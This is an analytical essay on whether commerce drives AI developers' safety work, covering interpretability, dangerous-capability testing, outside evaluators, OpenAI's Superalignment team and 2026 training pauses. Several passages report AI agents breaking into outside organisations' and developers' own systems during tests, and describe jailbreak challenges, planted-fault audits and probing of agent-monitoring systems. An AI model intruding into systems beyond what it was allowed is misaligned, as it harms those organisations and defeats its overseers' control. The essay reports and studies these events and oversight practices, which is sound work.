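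OpenAI then considered buying Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI.

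The talks suggest that a developer may value interpretability most after an accident. By then OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to want it, since further breaches could drive away customers and attract regulators. The price it considered was about a thousand times the roughly estimated $5.4 million a year in base pay for 16 researchers at Anthropic. The two sums are not directly comparable, because a purchase would bring in staff, software and perhaps customers. Still, a profit-seeking developer that had foreseen this demand could have built a large team for far less.

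### Expected payoffs and accidental ones

The audits, probes and billion-dollar start-up that critics can now cite are weak evidence that interpretability was a commercial bet from the start, unless Anthropic expected these uses. Most of them appeared long after the company began working on language models in 2021.

A speculative commercial motive is still possible. Suppose a company expected its team to cost $5 million a year for four years, with a 5 per cent chance of commercial success. It would break even on average if success were worth $400 million. A developer that hoped to become one of the world's largest companies might reasonably have taken that bet. But this calculation proves little, because it would justify almost any cheap research if the hoped-for payoff were large enough.

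There is little evidence of what Anthropic expected in 2021. Amodei gave his account four years later and is an interested party, and no public forecast or budget from the time confirms it. The state of the field lends it some support. He recalls that the conventional wisdom had long been that nobody could see inside these models, and superposition soon blocked the team's progress. Anthropic also published its results, which can bring recruits and a good reputation but lets competitors use the methods too. It was still releasing code in 2026, after Amodei had written of a unique advantage, though it may have kept its most valuable methods private.

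As with RLHF, then, payoff explains the later spread of interpretability better than its origin. It does not yet explain much of the work. The uses reported so far differ widely by method:

| Method | Main reported use | Payoff so far |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Cheaper misuse classifiers | Lower computing costs |
| Steering and the Jacobian lens | Audits before release | Indirect, from faults found early |
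| Sparse autoencoders | Finding hidden goals and faulty data | Small, since simpler methods often do as well |
| Circuit tracing | Explaining how a model reached an answer | None shown |

Even interpretability's successes look less impressive when simpler methods also work. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Marks, who worked on an exercise of this kind, later noted that searching the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the fault.

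No company reports its costs by method, so outsiders cannot use the table to calculate the share of spending that goes to interpretability. That share also depends on what counts as interpretability. Probes are the only method in the table with a measured saving, and the saving is on a safeguard that Anthropic did not have to run. If Marks is right that a probe used only as a classifier does not count as interpretability, developers have yet to show a direct payoff from any of their interpretability research.

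## Dangerous-capability tests and the time allowed for them before launch

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. Developers rely partly on the results to decide which biology and cybersecurity requests to block. Much of this testing happens in the weeks before a launch, when each extra week of testing delays revenue.

### From a threat model to a safeguard

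A test starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it and what help they would need. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on people with basic scientific training who want to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, among others. The company expects such people to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on preventing sustained guidance rather than the leak of a single fact.

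The developer then writes questions or scenarios that represent steps in the threat model, and tries to get the model's best performance on them. In a system card (a published report on a model's tests and safeguards) for an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at the model's maximum reasoning effort to find the upper limit of what the model can do. It runs everyday safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest effort, because most customers use the model that way. Testers often use a version without safety training, since refusals would hide the model's capabilities.

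The developer compares the results with a threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic training in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. A model that crosses it needs safeguards called ASL-3, which include classifiers, slower, after-the-fact monitoring, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and monitoring of black markets for stolen access.

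Because the threshold is written in words, somebody has to decide what score counts as significant help. One method is an uplift trial, in which one group of volunteers attempts a task with the model and another uses only ordinary sources. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten people in each group write plans that experts mark out of 100. The group with the model averages 48 and the other 20, with a standard deviation of 12 in each. The ratio of the averages is 2.4, below the developer's threshold of 3. But with such small groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.6 to 3.6, so the developer cannot rule out that the model crosses the threshold. With 40 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would be about 2.0 to 2.9, and the developer could rule it out.

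Even a large trial measures performance only on the chosen task. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of models acting together.

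### Why a company would pay for the answer

A company interested only in profit has little obvious reason to run these tests. A score above the threshold leads to restrictions, frustrated customers and perhaps a delay, and it leaves a written record that the company knew of the danger. Few buyers choose a model based on whether it can help with nerve agents, so a score below the threshold adds almost nothing to sales.

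Once a company has committed itself to a safety framework, dangerous-capability tests can save it money. Suppose the framework requires a $20 million safeguard unless tests rule out the danger, and a $2 million trial has a 40 per cent chance of doing so. The trial then saves an expected $8 million on the safeguard. Without the framework, the company would not have paid for the safeguard, so the trial would save nothing.

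Whether a company gains from rushing a test also depends on where the framework places the burden of proof. If the company must apply safeguards until it can rule out the danger, it still has to pay for them after a rushed, inconclusive test. If it needs safeguards only after a test has shown the danger, the same result lets it launch without them.

### Three precautionary ratings

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule that out, and its framework called for the same safeguards in both cases.

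OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. It rated the agent "High" for biological risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which summarises an OpenAI announcement, reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had already been attacking OpenAI's safeguards weekly since May with tools unavailable to the public.

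In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, the first Critical rating it had given, and two days later it began a limited release. The version for general users refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

In all three cases the company launched on the day it announced the rating or within days of it. For Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, the visible precaution was extra safeguards rather than extra time, though OpenAI also paused some training and internal work before releasing Astra. Commerce could explain this, because a company with an inconclusive result can add safeguards instead of testing further, and keeping its launch date may be worth more than the safeguards cost. A "Critical" rating also publicizes a model's power. But a company that cared only about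 the date could have saved the cost of the safeguards by treating the inconclusive result as a pass, and outsiders could hardly have proved it wrong.

The known costs of testing are modest for companies of this size. Anthropic offers between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak of its weapons safeguards. It estimates that the top payment comes to $520 an hour for a skilled attacker who needs 50 hours. The 50-hour figure matches its public challenge of February 2025, in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions but only four got through all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work each. A hundred top payments would cost $2.6 million. Trials with volunteers probably cost more and take longer, especially when novices do real laboratory work. Anthropic has also run an uplift trial with a jailbroken model, but its summary doesn't give the cost.

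Anthropic also decided for itself how strict the ASL-3 standard was. It acknowledged that the standard could be read as requiring protection against unlikely routes to harm, but rejected that reading partly because the costs would be disproportionate. Its large-scale tests with human attackers used earlier classifiers than the ones it deployed. Anthropic conceded that the deployed classifiers might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives. It also tested near-final versions, but described those results more briefly. The company therefore accepted a costly safeguard that its framework might have let it avoid, then designed the safeguard to limit the burden on its product.

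### From months to days at OpenAI

The best-known evidence that launch dates shorten testing is a July 2024 Washington Post report about OpenAI. The Post reported that the company had fitted its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

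OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o describes a longer process. More than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, examined successive versions from early March until late June 2024, about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. This does not contradict the Post, because the outside testers' search for faults was separate from the company's own tests against its thresholds. The last phase of outside testing used the full iPhone app, including features that OpenAI released later.

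The card must have appeared after the launch, since it covers testing in June. Other cards were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the first release experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. When a card is late, people start using the model before they can read the test results, though the tests may still have been done on time.

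In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that the newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts testing time at six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the sources also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. These articles all repeat the Financial Times investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

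OpenAI told the newspaper that automation had made its tests faster. When the publication Obsolete also asked about the story, OpenAI referred it to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

The automation argument is reasonable for tests that consist of questions. Software can ask a model thousands of questions overnight and have another model mark the answers. Automation helps much less with tests that depend on people. In Anthropic's public challenge, the fastest person to answer all eight questions needed an estimated 33 hours, which is most of a working week for one attack on one set of safeguards. A company that allows only a few days for testing can therefore automate its question sets, but it has to shorten or skip this kind of human testing,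 or do it on an earlier version of the model.

Borgmann, summarising the Financial Times report in *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, writes that OpenAI often ran dangerous-capability tests on earlier versions of its models. OpenAI gave a different account in a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), saying that outside testers of o3, which it launched days after the newspaper's report, received early versions and then the final launch candidates. Both accounts could be accurate if testers did most of their work before the final version arrived.

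GPT-4's six months are also a weaker baseline than they seem. Its outside testers included a team from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's warning that a reliable judgement would need experiments on the final version of GPT-4, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning (further training). Outside testers may therefore have gained better access to final models between 2023 and 2025 but lost most of their time to examine them.

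### What outsiders found in short windows

Hours of testing are hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing. Before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic paid outside bounty hunters to attack its cybersecurity classifiers, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. But UK AISI made progress towards one in what Anthropic's launch announcement calls a "brief initial testing window". The announcement does not give the window's length. If a specialist team got further in a short time than the bounty hunters did in more than 1,000 hours, a longer window would probably have been useful.

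METR lists among its publications two three-week exercises that tested the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026, one METR employee discovered several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems. That October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found a number of them in OpenAI's. Either company could easily afford three weeks of one or two people's time, so expense cannot explain why such exercises are rare. The larger deterrent is probably that testers see confidential systems and publish some of what they find.

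Other outside checks come too late to affect a launch. In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR says it had unredacted documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) used a similar arrangement to review the conclusion of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI systems that speed up AI research. It found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, in part because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with badly framed questions. Anthropic let METR publish this finding, which a company concerned only with its image would have avoided. But the review appeared in May, about three months after the report.

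METR had also argued in January 2025 that testing before a launch is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. An accident in July 2026 supported this argument. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open AI models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. The researchers acknowledged this limitation in their own report, so the point does not rest only on the magazine, whose parent company is suing OpenAI.

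### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Such access would largely remove the problem of short testing windows, because evaluators would already know a model as its launch approached.

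Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team has started work and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data or legally protected communications, and they normally cannot see the design of the models.

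OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR, Goodfire and two non-profit evaluators, Apollo Research and Transluce. The agreements are for pilot projects with fixed subjects. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. The published terms of the other two can be set beside those of METR at Anthropic:

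| Evaluator | Subject | Team and length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic can remove material only in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people, four months | What staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
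| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | No results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards for such arrangements yet, that the company expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but observes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was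 a main purpose of the original proposal.

OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way the remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

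Anthropic's arrangement also has problems. Before it began, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small, that some of its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time. Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

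OpenAI and Anthropic could both have expected indirect benefits from letting evaluators in. They made their promises after a summer of incidents, and by the time they signed the agreements, both had joined a voluntary White House accord that called for outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its programme to that accord. A wish to reassure officials would explain some kind of announcement, but it explains less well why Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's conclusions, since OpenAI's narrower terms were apparently enough to claim compliance with the accord.

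### Hours, versions and unfinished tests

Developers appear to have adopted dangerous-capability testing but let launch dates limit it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested successive models for years and have acted on inconclusive results at some cost, even though the tests do not improve the product. This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the claim that commerce explains what developers adopt. The evidence that launch dates shortened testing is credible for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, because two newspapers heard similar accounts from insiders. It is much weaker for Anthropic, where it rests mainly on one short testing window that the company itself disclosed, and for Google, where it consists only of late paperwork.

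To tell whether automation or haste explains the shorter testing windows, outsiders would need figures that companies rarely publish. For each model, these are the date each tester received the final version, the hours people spent testing it, and the tests planned and finished. Testers should finish as much of their plan as before if automation explains the shorter windows, and less if launch dates do, especially when a rival is about to release a model. A record of launches that companies postponed because testers asked for more time would be even stronger evidence.

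The quality of testers' access matters as much as the hours they get. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal for four "AI Assurance Levels" by AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The levels would let readers tell a shallow audit from a deep one. Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If every outside tester did the same for every launch, readers could see whether refusals and unfinished work became more common as release dates approached.

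## The Superalignment team and other promises of compute and staff

OpenAI shortened its safety tests but kept running them. Its research on controlling future AI systems fared worse. In July 2023 the company created the Superalignment team to do this research and publicly promised a large share of its computing power to the problem. It disbanded the team ten months later. The evidence comes from OpenAI's announcement, statements by people who left, anonymous accounts given to reporters, and testimony from a 2026 trial. OpenAI's records of who received how much computing power are not public.

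### The pledge and the team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) concerned superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. OpenAI expected RLHF to fail for such a system because people could not reliably judge its behaviour. The company gave itself four years to solve the problem. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Most of the company's previous alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

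OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, a frontier developer's main expense.

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then run it at very large scale. It would use AI to help people evaluate other AI systems and to search models for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could catch them. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. Little of this was likely to improve ChatGPT soon, and OpenAI described the team as an addition to its safety work on current products.

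### Refused requests and resignations

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised share of compute. Kahn (2024) explains in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed quarterly. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

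The sources feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and was changing it. The sources had a fair reason to stay anonymous, but readers still cannot tell how much each one knew first-hand.

In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and then publicly regretted it when the staff rebelled. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Sutskever formally left the company in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

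Leike publicly explained why he resigned. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute in recent months.

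### Two readings of 20 per cent

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20 per cent. OpenAI might have meant 20 per cent each year for four years, or 5 per cent a year. Suppose, for example, that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year, and that its total supply then doubled annually.

| Year | Total supply | 20 units a year, as share of total | 5 units a year, as share of total |
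|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% |

The generous reading requires 80 units in total, and the modest reading requires 20. Under either reading, the promise becomes easier to keep as the company grows, because it is tied to what OpenAI had in July 2023. A fifth of everything OpenAI acquired over the four years would have been 300 units, but the words "to date" seem to rule out that interpretation.

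Journalists also interpreted OpenAI's compute pledge differently. The Decoder described it as 20 per cent of "today's secured computing power", while the South China Morning Post referred to compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later deliveries.

Kahn's source raised a third possibility, that the team would get 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so on that schedule OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The anonymous accounts are good evidence that the team received far less than it was due under the generous reading, but they do not show whether it received less than 5 per cent.

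It was also unclear whose work would count. OpenAI had pledged the compute to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work. It did not disclose how much compute it had secured, whether that included chips it had ordered but not received, or who would keep count. Outsiders could have checked the pledge if OpenAI had set a number of chip-hours for each year, listed the qualifying projects, and let an independent person read the usage logs. The evaluators who began working inside OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 could read such logs if their agreements covered it.

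### Commerce and the other explanations

The commercial account fits the refusals well. Chips that one team uses are unavailable to the others, and after ChatGPT's success those chips could earn a great deal elsewhere. The benefits of the pledge came early, because the announcement also served as a recruitment advertisement and won praise from people who worried about AI risk. A company interested only in profit would therefore have had good reason to make the promise but much less reason to provide the chips.

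But nobody has reported what OpenAI did with the compute it refused the Superalignment team, or how often it refused requests from teams working on capabilities. If it turned down most teams, the refusals reflect a general shortage and are weak evidence of how it ranked safety.

The board conflict is a serious rival explanation. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after November 2023, and several said only Sutskever had enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the trouble had existed from the start. If that is right, the conflict worsened the shortage but did not cause it.

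Sutskever has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of lying, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was therefore already considering Altman's removal when OpenAI announced the team he was to lead. Helen Toner, another former board member, testified that the dismissal had no single cause, according to Fortune (2026).

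Retaliation by Altman explains the team's lack of compute less well than the loss of an ally does. Murati, who reportedly helped decide on the refusals, was herself a critic of Altman. She accused him in testimony of telling different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*), but Musk's case was about the company's move away from its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle why the team lacked compute.

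The team's loss of an ally is hard to separate from commerce, even though it is not a commercial cause in itself. If the team could get chips only while a co-founder argued for it, OpenAI's normal process must have favoured other uses. Leike's personal disagreement with the leadership is also hard to separate from commerce, because by his own account it was about priorities.

OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted the research, as some outsiders did from the beginning. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the compute but was deeply sceptical of the plan, which he thought didn't make the hard parts of the problem any easier. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, so the team had little chance to prove such critics wrong.

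The law professor Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, thinks the team had not become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid, prestigious work on capabilities. This is good evidence that the two researchers still valued the project, but not evidence of what the executives who allocated the chips thought. Salib also argues that closing the team after ten months was irresponsible even if those executives had honestly changed their minds. He may be right, but that would not show that they closed it for commercial reasons.

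Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike on X that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They called for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. That change would move effort closer to the product, as the commercial account predicts, but someone with no interest in profit could also favour it. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers later made a similar choice for reasons unrelated to customers.

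### Where the people went

OpenAI presented the closure as a reorganisation, which was partly true. It offered the remaining members other work, and Bloomberg reported that it was folding the team into its broader research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, said some of them had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI also set up a safety and security committee in May 2024. It still had alignment tests in late 2026, when it asked Transluce to assess their quality.

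But many of the staff left. Kokotajlo, a former employee who had lost trust in the company's leaders, estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024, he estimated, only about 16 remained. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) names eight who had left after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another co-founder. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

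If Kokotajlo's figures are roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half its long-term safety specialists within months, whatever happened to the projects. Reorganisation therefore explains the team's closure better than it explains why so many people left. It is unknown whether the staff who stayed received any of the promised compute.

Superalignment is good evidence for the mixed version of the commercial account, in which commerce is the main driver but not the only one. OpenAI promised to spend heavily on work that would bring in little revenue soon, and apparently did not do so when chips were scarce. The board conflict probably hastened the team's end. The case is weaker evidence of why OpenAI made the promise, since a company could have written the same announcement whether it was sincere or seeking recruits.

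### Two more closures at OpenAI

In October 2024, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, was leaving after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage explains that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and that he had already given the company's leaders much of the advice he had to give. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but he praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture and encouraged people to work there.

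Brundage's economists moved to work under OpenAI's new chief economist. The company distributed the other members among several teams, and some projects went to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Rosie Campbell, a member of the Readiness team, testified for Musk's side in 2026. She said she could have looked for another job inside OpenAI but left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She also said that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products while she was there. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered her testimony, reports that Superalignment also ended at the end of 2024, but it ended about seven months earlier.

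The simplest explanation for this closure is the departure of the team's head. A shortage of chips cannot explain it, because policy advice needs very little compute. A commercial motive is possible if the team's publications had become awkward for OpenAI. Brundage did find the company's limits on publishing too tight, but he considered some limits reasonable and had helped write its policies on them.

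The Mission Alignment team lasted until early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, cites OpenAI's own, more technical-sounding description of the job as keeping its systems safe and aligned with human values. If the job was mainly to promote the mission, the closure had little effect on how safe the models were.

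Three times, OpenAI gave long-term concerns a separate team and then dispersed it, twice after a leader had left. Each time it could truthfully say that it had reassigned people. But work becomes hard to follow when it passes from one short-lived team to another. Some of the Readiness team's projects moved to Mission Alignment, which closed little more than a year later. Superalignment is the only case with much direct evidence that safety research lost a competition for resources.

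### Staff moved towards safety in 2026

Anthropic, by contrast, temporarily moved staff to security and safeguards work. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences against outside attackers and the company's own AI agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that roughly 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

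The 150 engineers were about 5 per cent of the company's roughly 3,000 people. At a hypothetical $400,000 a year each, three months of their time would cost $15 million, and delaying features may well have cost more. Anthropic published this account on 31 August, after its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, so it had reason to show that it took security seriously. It says the transfer began months before those incidents came to light, but no outsider has confirmed the dates or the numbers.

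A company interested only in profit might have made a similar transfer, because better security protects a valuable model from theft and business customers will pay for reliability and privacy. The transfer shows that Anthropic would delay products for this purpose, but it is weak evidence of a motive beyond commerce. Moving researchers from training to safeguards is somewhat better evidence, though Anthropic does not say how many moved. OpenAI also accepted some delay in 2026 when it paused training.

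Some additions to safety staff are much less conspicuous. In July 2026 Anthropic was recruiting 32 specialists to prevent its models from being used for purposes such as weapons development, cybercrime and fraud, according to OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. That is more people than OpenAI reassigned when it closed Superalignment. The comparison is rough, because the 32 jobs had not yet been filled and preventing misuse is different work from aligning a superintelligence.

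### Counting teams and counting effort

Closing a team can show what a company gives up when it is short of chips or people, but it is a poor measure of the company's total safety effort. Suppose a developer has 25 safety researchers in a named team and 60 in other departments. It closes the team, ten people leave, and over the next year it hires 30 more elsewhere. It now has 105 safety staff, up from 85, though most outsiders will have heard only about the closure. But if the new staff all work on misuse filters, research on future systems has still shrunk.

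Team closures are easier to see than gradual hiring because they tend to come with resignations, and people who resign sometimes explain why in public. Gradual hiring gives reporters less to write about. But companies do publicise some growth, as OpenAI did when it announced Superalignment. A team can also keep its name and place on the organisation chart while managers refuse it the resources it needs. For most of the ten months Superalignment existed, an outsider counting teams would have recorded it as an increase in OpenAI's safety effort.

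## Withheld models and paused training

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a finished model from the public and stopped some training. Such measures can cost more than a classifier or a research team, because the developer gives up revenue and lets rivals gain ground. Most of the training stoppages followed incidents at four developers in which AI models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission.

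Customers can see that a model is not on sale, but only the developer knows whether a training run has stopped. Information about the dates and scope of the training pauses therefore comes almost entirely from the companies.

### What stopped and for how long

| Measure | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April to 9 June | Public sale of a Mythos-class model | Sale to selected organisations |
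| OpenAI's training pause | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and product work |
| OpenAI's largest planned run | Until 28 August | One large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller runs |
| Anthropic's training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Lower-risk training |
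| OpenAI's wider pause | 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Sale of existing models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | An October launch | Sale of GPT-6 models |
| Anthropic's next large model | November to January at the earliest | The first stage of training | Smaller-scale research |

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Many of these tasks involve running code or using online tools, so a model can do damage before its release.

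On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company soon restored a limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run restarted on 28 August. If the hold on that run began on 20 July, it lasted 39 days. The company kept working on its customer products in the meantime, according to Fortune (2026).

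OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because the model might have crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI had not announced a launch date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official confirmed the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

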